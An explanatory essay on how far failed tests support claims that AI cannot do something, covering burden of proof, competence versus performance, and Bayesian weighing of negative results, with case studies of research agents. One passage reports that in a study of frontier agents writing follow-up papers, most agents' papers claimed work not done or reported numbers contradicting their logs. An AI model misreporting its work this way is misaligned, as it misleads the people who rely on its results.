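# Claims about what AI cannot do: the burden of proof and the weight of negative results

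## What a claim of inability says

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model, a kind of AI system, or AI in general cannot do a given task. Examples are "Language models can't do arithmetic" and "No computer will ever write a good novel". People usually base such claims on a negative result, meaning a test in which a system failed or a study that found no effect. The claims tend to be broader than the tests behind them. Someone who says "AI can't do research" might mean that one program did badly for a week, or that no machine anyone could build would be able to do research. Evidence that establishes the first gives almost no support to the second.

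A *model* is a trained neural network, in practice a large file of numbers (its weights) that turns an input into an output. Nobody can test the weights alone. The tester also has to choose a *setup*, which includes the prompt, any tools such as a web browser, the budget of time and money, and the scoring method. On long tasks, a large part of the setup is the *harness* (or scaffold), the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model (an "agent") equals a language model plus a harness. When an agent fails, it therefore takes further work to find out whether the model or the harness was at fault.

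Many tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, warn that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a system does in real use, partly because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be far less capable than this year's.

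The distinction between capability and reliability causes the most trouble. A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. *Reliability* is how often the system succeeds at a task it is able to do. A model that solves a certain kind of problem three times in ten has the capability but is unreliable. It is useless to someone who wants to hand over the work without checking it, but someone who can check answers easily can let it try ten times. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

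### Five claims of rising strength

Most inability claims fit one of five forms.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Single finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This model failed this test in this setup | A record of the run and a correct score | An error in the record or the scoring |
| 2. This model cannot do the task in any setup | Failures across many prompts, harnesses, tools and budgets, after a serious effort to get the model's best performance | One genuine success by that model in any setup |
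| 3. No current AI can do it | The same effort spent on every frontier model, unreleased ones included | One genuine success by any existing system |
| 4. This kind of system cannot do it at any scale | A theorem about the kind of system, or a known obstacle that persists as models grow | One system of that kind, of any size, that succeeds |
| 5. No machine can do it | An argument that covers every possible machine | One machine of any design that succeeds |

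Each step down the table needs a premise that the evidence for the row above does not supply. Going from a failed test to "this model cannot" requires the premise that no better prompt, tool or harness would have let the model pass. "No current AI can" adds the premise that no other model is better at the task. "This kind of system cannot" adds that larger models will fail for the same reason, and "no machine can" adds that no other design avoids that cause of failure. If a language model passes tomorrow in a new setup, that pass refutes the claim about the model and every broader claim that covers it, but the report that it failed last week stays true.

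The premises have often been wrong. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) recalls that it took people several months after the broad release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to discover that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Any earlier judgement of its limits was partly a judgement of the prompt. Bowman also notes that a model will often fail a task consistently while a new one, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does it well. He is just as wary of single successes, because a model may have memorised the answer or someone may have picked the one good run out of many, which is why the table includes the word "genuine".

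### Two research questions, handed to agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong a claim a careful negative result can support. The study examined whether agents could do research in which nobody supplies a score to improve, and the researcher has to decide which hypotheses to test and when to give up on one. Automatically scored benchmarks leave out this kind of work. Blind peer review covers it but is noisy. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

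The team therefore devised what it calls a shadow evaluation. It gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. One of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the result as if reviewing for a top conference. The team used two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in one was whether the "personas" of language models can be measured and controlled by adjusting the models' weights. The other required a detector that sounds an alarm when TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, has become materially less accurate on new data.

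Each agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors, a virtual computer and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers, and the only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the harness. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. But the personas agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on one method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours on little evidence, and did not change direction in the remaining 110 hours. AI reviewers kept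 finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both clear rejections.

### Where the evidence runs out

The evidence for the first and weakest claim is good. Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw with six days and $3,000, did not produce an acceptable paper on either question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which reviewer bias does not explain.

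It is much less clear whether Opus 4.8 could do the task in *any* setup. The team ran two pilots, read the logs, revised the harness and raised the model's reasoning effort. Raising the reasoning effort improved the papers, which suggests that the setup was still limiting the model, at least in the pilots. The OpenClaw bug forced the team to reset the session 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two runs had very different numbers of resets and failed in the same way. Before the experiments, they had asked twelve coauthors whether a stronger harness could fix a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. In *Nature*'s news report, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) carries in Chinese, an outside expert said that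 the system had too few guardrails and that a tighter harness would solve part of the problem.

The team's own rerun gives that objection some force. The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and added a loop that sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. That is still bad budgeting, but it is a different failure from leaving money unspent. Because the model and the harness changed together, nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

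The rerun is also the study's main evidence for the third claim, that no current AI can do such research. Kirgis and colleagues again saw many of the same faults, such as underpowered experiments, no novel contribution and sloppy figures. They report no grade from the paper's author this time, so the resemblance is their own judgment, and it concerns only one of the two questions. They tested two models from two companies, which is a small sample of "current AI". They could not test Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

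In *Into the Unknown*, a larger study of a related task, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the directions and set the conditions for success, which the agents could read in advance. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. This is considerably better evidence about the systems of late 2026 than three runs. It still doesn't establish that no current AI can do the task, since each model worked in a single harness and a strict pass required a yes on every item of a long checklist. The automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models tested.

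Neither study supports the fourth claim, that language-model agents will fail at any scale. That would take a trend across model sizes or an agreed cause, and the shadow evaluation's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgment or "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Two failed projects are also not evidence either way on the claim that no machine can do research.

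The TabPFN agent made this mistake in its own paper. It tried a handful of signals from inside the network, found that none detected the problem, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy, though he added that in his experience those particular signals don't work. The agent had a sound negative result about the signals it tried, but it extended that result to all the signals it hadn't tried.

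Press coverage has overgeneralized less. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports only what happened. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026) opens by saying that AI agents still cannot carry out original scientific research autonomously, which generalizes from two machine-learning questions to all of science.

### "Cannot", "does not reliably" and "does not yet"

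Kirgis and colleagues hedge carefully, but their claim varies in strength. In the abstract, they write that the agents "could not make substantial progress", which describes what happened. By the end of the introduction, they call the results early evidence that "today's frontier models cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions", which is a claim about capability and about more models than they tested. Later, they describe agents as "not yet capable". Two of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), put the strong version in the title of their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but call the findings tentative in the text.

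These wordings need different evidence. "Cannot" denies a capability, and one genuine success refutes it. "Does not reliably" is a claim about frequency, which isolated successes don't refute and only a measured success rate can settle. "Does not yet" combines a dated statement about the present with an expectation about the future, which needs its own evidence. One reader of the essay reasonably asked what the "yet" was based on, and two failed runs cannot answer that. The opposite mistake is to leave the date off "cannot", so that a finding from one summer reads like a permanent fact.

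*Into the Unknown* gives a measured example of the difference between being unable to do something and not doing it reliably. One of its conditions was integrity, which meant that an agent's paper must not claim work the agent never did or report numbers that contradict its own logs. GPT-6 Astra met this condition on 11 of 15 papers, by its own grading. If those grades are right, "GPT-6 Astra cannot write an honest follow-up paper" is false, but "GPT-6 Astra does not reliably write one" is true, and only the second claim would matter to a laboratory that wanted to publish the results unread. Six of the nine agents met the condition on none of their 15 papers, but 15 attempts are too few to show whether they cannot meet it or only rarely do.

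People easily switch between these claims in a dispute. Three papers written by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, went through blind review at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That refutes the claim that no AI can write a paper good enough to pass such a review. Kirgis and colleagues object that developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, so an acceptance shows little about how *reliably* a system produces good research. They are right, but a system can be capable of writing such a paper without doing so dependably, so both sides may be correct.

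The task in a claim of inability sometimes changes during the argument. From August to November 2026, nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on the preprint platform alphaXiv. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) summed up the experiment as rigorous research that still needs human guidance. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints. They scored the agents higher on experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00 out of 10) and lower on novelty (7.05 to 7.45). People had chosen the general directions and set the budgets. Readers will see a refutation of "AI can't do research" if they take "research" to mean running and writing up a sound experiment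 within a given direction, but not if they take it to mean picking a problem worth solving or satisfying an expert who has spent months on it.

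## Who has to prove what

People who agree on what "research" means and on which of the five claims is in dispute can still disagree about who has to supply the evidence. The *burden of proof* is the duty to give evidence for a position. If that duty isn't met, everyone may assume the opposite. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden.

The terms "burden of proof" and "standard of proof" come from the courts. In a criminal trial under English or American law, the prosecutor bears the burden and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the person who sues bears the burden but has to meet a lower standard, showing only that the claim is more likely true than not.

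Disputes that seem to be about who has the burden of proof are sometimes about what standard AI should meet. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, draws on tests by Apple researchers in which language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. He admits that many people also get the eight-disc version wrong, but he still counts the failures against the models because he thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a computer. Evidence that models do as well as people therefore falls short of his standard.

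The burden can also move during an argument. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, separate a global burden, which stays with whoever wants to establish the main conclusion, from local burdens, which attach to single steps. Kirgis and colleagues carried the global burden for their claim that today's frontier models cannot do open-ended research. A critic who blames the bug in OpenClaw takes on a local burden and must give some reason to think that the session resets caused the failure. The team passes that local burden back to the critic by comparing its two runs, but it still carries the global burden.

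A court needs rules like these because it has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that a discussion is often meant only to make people more or less confident of something, which doesn't require crossing a threshold. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) still defends the legal model as a useful guide to ordinary argument. For AI, much depends on what the answer is for. Someone who is merely curious whether models can plan experiments can settle on "probably not very well", but an official who has to approve or ban a system must make a decision, and the harm from each kind of mistake then affects who should have to prove what.

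### Both sides assert something

The popular rule is that whoever asserts must prove, and "AI cannot do X" is an assertion too. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, find a version of the rule in Berkeley's dialogues, where one speaker insists that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative". They also cite experiments by Jeremy Bailenson, whose subjects tended to put the burden on whoever had started the argument, but it would be odd if the burden depended on who spoke first.

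Pigliucci and Boudry explain why restricting the rule to positive assertions doesn't repair it. "Some model can do X" means the same as "not every model fails at X" (in symbols, ∃x A(x) is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬A(x)), so anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one and shift the burden to the other side. The restricted rule also gives the wrong answer in clear cases. Historians affirm that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the concentration camps, but the burden lies on anyone who denies it, because the historians supplied their evidence long ago.

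Another way to repair the burden-of-proof argument is to appeal to the saying that nobody can prove a negative, but some negatives are easy to prove. Pigliucci and Boudry quote the psychologist Terence Hines, who puts the burden on people with extraordinary claims partly because nobody can disprove even Santa Claus. They reply that they could quickly prove that they have far less than a million dollars in their pockets. A report that one model failed one test is also a negative that is easy to prove. It is hard to prove that no machine can do a task, and just as hard to disprove that some machine will eventually do it, because both claims cover every possible machine.

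The burden of proof depends largely on whether someone withholds a claim or makes the opposite one. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* reprints a 1987 passage by the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote that the true sceptic calls a claim "not proved rather than disproved" and so has nothing to prove. A critic who says there is evidence that disproves the claim is making a claim too, and must support it. Saying "AI cannot do X" therefore requires much more than saying "Nobody has shown that AI can do X", which only requires having read the literature.

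Sceptics have a tactical reason to blur the difference between "AI cannot do this" and "AI has not been shown to do this". Pigliucci and Boudry repeat a comparison by Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, who likened the side without the burden of proof to a garrison that is safe inside its fort but may lose everything if it marches out to fight. A sceptic who says "cannot" gives up that protection by making a claim that needs proof, and will often fall back on "not shown" when asked for it.

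Pigliucci and Boudry place the burden of proof on the side whose position is less plausible given what everyone already knows, and they measure plausibility by the consensus of relevant experts. This rule works well for claims about flying saucers but badly for most interesting claims about AI, because the experts on AI disagree. In a footnote, they suggest that where experts are silent, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes the "new or interesting claim", but this doesn't settle which side has the burden when "AI can do original science" and "AI will never do original science" are both interesting claims.

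### The burden on whoever claims an ability

The sceptic Michael Shermer, in another passage that Pigliucci and Boudry quote, says that anyone with an extraordinary claim has to prove that it "has more validity than the one almost everyone else accepts". Applied to AI, this would mean assuming that a system lacks an ability until someone demonstrates it. The first reason for doing so is that most systems can't do most things, so "it can't" is the better guess before any testing. The second is that if a system does have an ability, its defenders can prove it with one genuine success, whereas no number of failures would prove their opponents right, so it saves time to ask the defenders first. The third is that people tend to mistake fluent text for understanding, so credulity is the error to guard against.

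The worry about credulity has shaped how researchers study language models. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the worry reasonable, citing a 2022 essay by the linguist Emily Bender whose title includes "Resist the Urge to be Impressed". But they think it has produced a double standard. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, the behaviour seen on a particular test, and they use the distinction to question both the successes and the failures of human subjects. A student may cheat her way to a good mark, or know the material and fail out of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers studying language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. They ask whether a model with a good score had memorised the answers, but accept a bad score as evidence that the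 model lacks the ability.

The argument's premises support withholding belief or starting from a low estimate, but they don't support its conclusion that the system lacks the ability. A defender can reply that the default was only a working assumption, which the first good demonstration will easily overturn. That reply is fine if people can avoid treating the assumption as a finding. Researchers on animal minds have been trying to avoid that mistake for decades.

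### What a default of "no ability" costs

An experimenter testing whether chimpanzees can tell what others are thinking starts with a *null hypothesis*, a default that stands unless the data give reason to reject it. In this field the null is almost always that the animal lacks the trait. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, which here means crediting animals with a trait they don't have. Failing to reject a false null is a Type II error. Psychology students learn early that Type I errors are worse.

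Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, argue that this preference does not justify a lean towards denying human traits to animals, which they call *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for cutting out the human. They argue, there and in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, that the definition of a Type II error is ambiguous. It can mean failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which only leaves something true unsaid, or *accepting* one, which is a more serious mistake because it asserts something false. They call the second a Type IIA error. Sceptics can therefore call their errors mild only if they don't claim that apes lack the trait. If they do claim this and are wrong, their mistake is as bad as wrongly claiming that apes have the trait, and they lose their reason for preferring it.

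Suppose a laboratory tests an AI model for 100 abilities. The model has 40 of them, but the tests detect only 30 of those. The laboratory can accurately report the other 70 as "not shown", but if it reports them as "cannot", ten of those statements are false and a reader cannot tell which ten.

In animal research, the default assumption that an ability is absent does turn into a claim that it is absent. Daniel Povinelli, a prominent sceptic about ape minds, and two colleagues concluded in a 2008 paper that only humans evolved the ability to reinterpret the world symbolically, and that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". Andrews and Huss, who quote the paper, add that such statements abound in the sceptics' writing.

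It is also unclear which hypothesis should be the default. One statistics textbook advises choosing the dull or disappointing outcome, but people disagree about which outcome that is. Some would be astonished if apes could infer others' mental states, while others would be equally astonished if apes shared none of our psychological traits. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that because close relatives share ancestry, similarity should be the default, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim a difference.

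Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, calls the result an "underattribution bias". In her 2014 draft, she distinguishes two features of the method that contribute to it: the extra guard against false positives, which earlier critics had focused on, and the choice of null hypothesis, which they had neglected. She would keep the guard but use the hypothesis with the best evidence as the null, instead of the simplest one. The philosopher Elliott Sober wrote, in a line quoted by Millière and Rathkopf, that to avoid bias "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, treats these proposals as the two main replacements for the old rule, with Mikhalevich choosing a default case by case and Sober using none.

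Mikhalevich's proposal would change many judgements about language models. It would be unreasonable to assume, before testing, that a model that writes good Python cannot write JavaScript, because evidence from similar tasks favours the ability. For a task unlike anything a machine has done before, the evidence might still favour starting from "no ability". When simplicity is the default, simple hypotheses also face a lower standard of proof. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* notes that animal researchers accept them on less evidence than equally explanatory complex ones, so anyone arguing for the richer ability bears the initial burden of proof and must also provide more evidence.

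### The burden on whoever claims a limit

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing put the burden of proof on those who say machines can't do something. He described "arguments from various disabilities", which claim that nobody will ever make a machine do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience or doing something really new. "No support is usually offered for these statements," he wrote, and he guessed that they came from an unconscious induction. A person has seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that machines are necessarily like that.

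Turing thought it was a poor use of induction to infer what machines can't do from the narrow sample people had seen. Many of those machines' limitations came from their very small storage capacity, which engineers could enlarge. He compared the inference to that of English children, who may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. His reply removes a bad reason for believing in the limits, but it doesn't show that a machine will ever do the things people said it couldn't, such as enjoy strawberries.

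Anyone who concludes from failed tests that a whole kind of system has a limit must supply a further premise to support that conclusion.

In June 2025 the AI researcher Lawrence Chan spelled out what that would take for language models. He was replying to Marcus and to the Apple paper, after rerunning some of its puzzles, and he placed both in a sixty-year line of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. He made three demands of anyone who wants to add to it:

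1. The claim should rest on a strong empirical trend or on a theorem that applies to the systems in question. A few toy problems aren't enough, since machine learning has a long history of toy results that failed to generalise.
2. It should deal with what makes people optimistic, such as fluent conversation, working code and broad knowledge. The critic has to explain why the limit doesn't show up there and why it will matter later.
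3. It should give a reason why the limit will persist "despite continuing AI progress and the best efforts of researchers trying to overcome them".

Chan also named findings that could persuade him. One would be that developers can't train models with more computing power than they use now. Others would be that irrelevant details in a prompt keep distracting models as they improve, or that their reliability stops rising far below the human level.

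Marcus meets these demands better than one might expect. He argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples and fail outside it, and he says he has found this since 1998, when networks were far simpler. A fault that has persisted through 27 years of redesign is at least a candidate for an empirical trend. His account also explains why models write fluent English, since their training data contains a great deal of it. But the account is weak unless someone can say in advance what lies outside the range, because it would fit any result if every success were counted as inside and every failure as outside.

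Marcus's case is weakest on the third demand. Developers might keep widening the range of training data, or have the model write a program instead of working out each disc move itself. Either could make the limit stop mattering, even if it remained. Marcus considers the program and answers that "even this is not reliable". That is fair for the models of mid-2025, but he gives no reason why it should stay true.

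A sceptic can object that Chan asks too much, because the third demand requires critics to foresee every remedy that thousands of researchers might try. Pigliucci and Boudry describe a similar trap in debates on the paranormal, where believers produce one challenge after another and the sceptic can't answer them all. They call this a "mug's game". On such terms, every ability that nobody has demonstrated would count as possible until someone ruled it out.

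The reply is that only claims of *fundamental* limits have to meet these demands. Someone who says that current models often make mistakes in long calculations only needs to show those mistakes. Chan himself wrote that the best models of the time could not wholly replace even moderately competent software engineers. And a critic's failure to establish a limit does not show that models have the ability in question.

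### The same demands for optimists

If these demands are fair, people who predict that AI *will* do something should meet similar ones. They would need to present a strong trend or an applicable theorem, explain why models still fail at closely related tasks, and give a reason to expect progress to continue despite the obstacles.

Narrow forecasts can meet the demand for a trend. Chan recalls that in 2019 GPT-2 could barely string sentences together, in 2020 GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic, and by 2025 models often completed software tasks that take people an hour. For a prediction about somewhat longer software tasks, this is progress on roughly the right measure. It is much weaker support for a prediction about scientific judgement, and two papers that their human counterparts graded in one summer are not a trend anyone can extrapolate.

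Theorems support optimism about AI less than they seem to. Millière and Rathkopf cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a language model can in principle compute more when it writes out intermediate steps. Such a result shows what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but it doesn't show that training will ever find that setting.

Explaining the present failures is harder. The agents in the shadow evaluation were good at engineering and bad at changing course. "The next model will be bigger" doesn't explain that combination any better than "it doesn't really reason" does. On the obstacles, the optimist has to argue that money, chips and data won't run out, and so has to rule out the findings that Chan says could persuade him of a limit.

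Sweeping claims about what AI can or cannot do fail to meet the burden of proof, though narrow ones can meet it. Without a deadline, the optimist has the easier claim, because "some future system will do X" is true if a single approach works, whereas "none ever will" requires every approach to fail. But no observation can refute the optimist's claim. Setting a date, such as 2030, removes most of the advantage because either side can then be proved wrong.

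### The burden on whoever departs from the trend

Some optimists assume that the trend in AI progress will continue, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to break. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it strikingly plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and said that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

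The general form of this rule is old. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a study of ordinary argument, finds that the burden falls on the speaker who challenges accepted opinion, so someone who says that 2 + 2 is 5 rather than 4 has to argue for it. The philosopher Richard Heck (2017) compares burden-of-proof talk to the game King of the Hill, in which whoever is on top stays there until someone knocks them off. Supporters of a trend need three premises to make it the default view: the trend has held for years, earlier predictions that it would stop were wrong, and nothing about the task in dispute marks it as an exception.

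The last of these is usually the weak one, because there are many trends to choose from, and if the trend sets the burden, whoever chooses it decides which side has to prove its case. Marcus can point to the failures outside the training range that he has been reporting since 1998. Benchmark scores show a rising trend, but the dispute is often about tasks that benchmarks leave out.

Turing's complaint about induction from a small sample of machines also applies here, because a few years of models are a small sample too, and a trend across them may not continue. A child who is 102 centimetres tall at four and grows six centimetres a year would be over two and a half metres tall at thirty if that rate continued.

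Defenders of the trend have a good reply when they know what drives it. Turing observed that machines were improving, but he also traced particular limitations to small storage, which was growing. If a model fails at a task because it can take in too little text at once, and developers keep raising that amount, a sceptic should have to explain why the failure will persist. Without such a link between the failure and what is improving, the trend is still some evidence of progress on the task, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the sceptic.

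### The burden on everyone alike

Dare and Kingsbury conclude that in inquiries that aim at truth, "the burden of proof is on all of us alike". They argue that an uneven burden is legitimate only if it serves the purpose of the practice. Formal debates exist to compare the skill of the debaters, so a bad argument stands until the other team attacks it. Criminal courts protect rights, which sometimes keeps them from reaching the truth. A New Zealand court, for example, dismissed a cannabis charge against the campaigner Chris Fowlie because police had found the drug in his pocket through an illegal search. When people only want to know what is true, accepting one view on less evidence than they require for its rival makes them more likely to be wrong.

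Dare and Kingsbury's example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1983, when doctors blamed excess acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions to its annual meeting, including Marshall's. He and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse the treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on treating the acid theory as a default. They grant that doctors also had a practical reason for caution, since the existing drugs were safe and healed most patients.

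Dare and Kingsbury argue that defenders of an established theory have the same duty as everyone else to support their claims, but have usually met it already. This is their answer to the objection that science would stall if every challenger could reopen every question on equal terms. On their view, a consensus summarizes that past work and adds nothing to it. Pigliucci and Boudry would word this differently, since they let the consensus set the burden. In practice the two views are close, because under both a challenger needs strong evidence against a well-supported theory, and less if the support turns out to be thin.

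This is the best rule for claims about AI when nobody has to act on the answer. The reasons for assigning the burden of proof in other ways then count as evidence. Most systems can't do most things, which is a reason to start with a low estimate for an unfamiliar task. Past predictions about limits have failed, which is a reason to distrust the next one. A failed test is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the system was to pass if it had the ability.

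Dare and Kingsbury do allow an uneven burden of proof where it helps people find the truth. Most countries make taxpayers prove their income, because taxpayers have the records. Similarly, AI developers have the logs, the failed runs and the unreleased models, while outsiders such as Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5. A developer who announces that a model can do research should therefore publish the failed attempts along with the successes, and one who says a model can't do something dangerous should show how hard its staff tried to get the model to do it.

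## What a failed test shows about an ability

Psychologists who study infants and animals have worked for decades on how much a failed test reveals about an ability, because their subjects can't explain what went wrong.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they actually say. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives everyday examples. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most English speakers also get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, although they know the grammar of every clause. An English speaker who doesn't follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge itself. An observer who saw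 only that the listener hadn't understood could not tell whether the listener lacked working memory or knowledge.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard in an experiment. These definitions avoid the objection some people make that machines don't "know" anything.

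Infants can perform poorly even when they have the underlying competence. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore devised a test that requires only looking. Infants watched puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and they stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

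A system can also perform well on a test without having the ability being tested. In *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, Fodor (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on logical deduction problems. BERT solved nearly all the test problems generated by the same method as the training problems. Its accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers used a slightly different method to draw problems from the same range, and on the harder problems it was close to guessing. BERT had picked up statistical quirks of the first method that happened to predict the right answers. Anyone who had seen only the first scores would have credited it with an ability to reason that it didn't have.

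An *auxiliary factor* is anything other than the ability under test that makes a system fail, such as a baby's clumsy hands or, for a language model, a confusing prompt or too small a budget for reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They treat both successes and failures as evidence that later findings can overturn, which leaves open how much weight a particular failure deserves.

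### How much a failure should change the estimate

Logic textbooks list the *argument from ignorance* as a fallacy. The usual example is "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they exist". "Nobody has shown that this model can plan, so it can't" has the same form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir trace the textbook view to John Locke and say this view might surprise scientists, who routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence.

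Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, explain the discrepancy in terms of probability. They argue that some arguments from ignorance are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Someone who glances into a garage and sees no car can be almost certain that there is no car, because they would almost certainly have seen one. They would learn very little from glancing at a carpet and seeing no contact lens, because a lens is easy to miss.

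The *detection rate* expresses this as a number. It is the probability that a test shows an ability in a system that has it. Call it *d*, and let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability. Suppose for now that a system without the ability never passes. A system can then fail because it has the ability and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or because it lacks the ability, with probability 1 − p. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a system has the ability even though it failed:

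P(ability | failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 50 of 100 systems have an ability and a test detects it in 90% of those 50, then 45 of them pass and five fail. The other 50 all fail. Five of the 55 failures come from systems with the ability, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has it from 50% to about 9%. If the test detects the ability in only 30% of the systems that have it, 35 of them fail along with the other 50, and the probability after a failure is still about 41%.

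| Probability of the ability before the test | After a failure, if the detection rate is 30% | After a failure, if the detection rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

Two reasonable people can see the same failure and reach different conclusions. After a failure on the better test, someone who began 90% confident that the system has the ability should be about 47% confident, while someone who began at 10% can regard the question as almost settled. A second failure on an equally good test would lower the first person's confidence to about 8%, provided the two tests would miss the ability for unrelated reasons. If a faulty tool spoiled both tests, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

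The formula also shows that many people arguing over a single failed test should be discussing the detection rate, which somebody could measure, instead of whether the model "really" failed.

### Measuring the detection rate

Laboratory scientists check a test with a *positive control*, a sample that they know contains the substance they are looking for. If the test misses the substance in that sample, a negative result on an unknown sample means little. AI testers can do the same by running their test on a person or model that has already shown the ability elsewhere. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, a good positive control would be a capable researcher working through the same interface with the same budget and deadline. If most such researchers also produced papers that deserved rejection, the agents' failure would be much weaker evidence that the agents lack the ability.

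Estimating a detection rate precisely takes a fair number of controls. If nine out of ten pass, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If a system was as likely as not to have the ability before the test, the probability that it has the ability given that it failed could be anywhere from under 1% to about 31%.

Human controls are also limited because a test may detect an ability much better in people than in machines. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a task demand that is trivial for people may not be for a language model. A control that resembles the system being tested is therefore more informative, and the best one may be the same system doing a closely related task.

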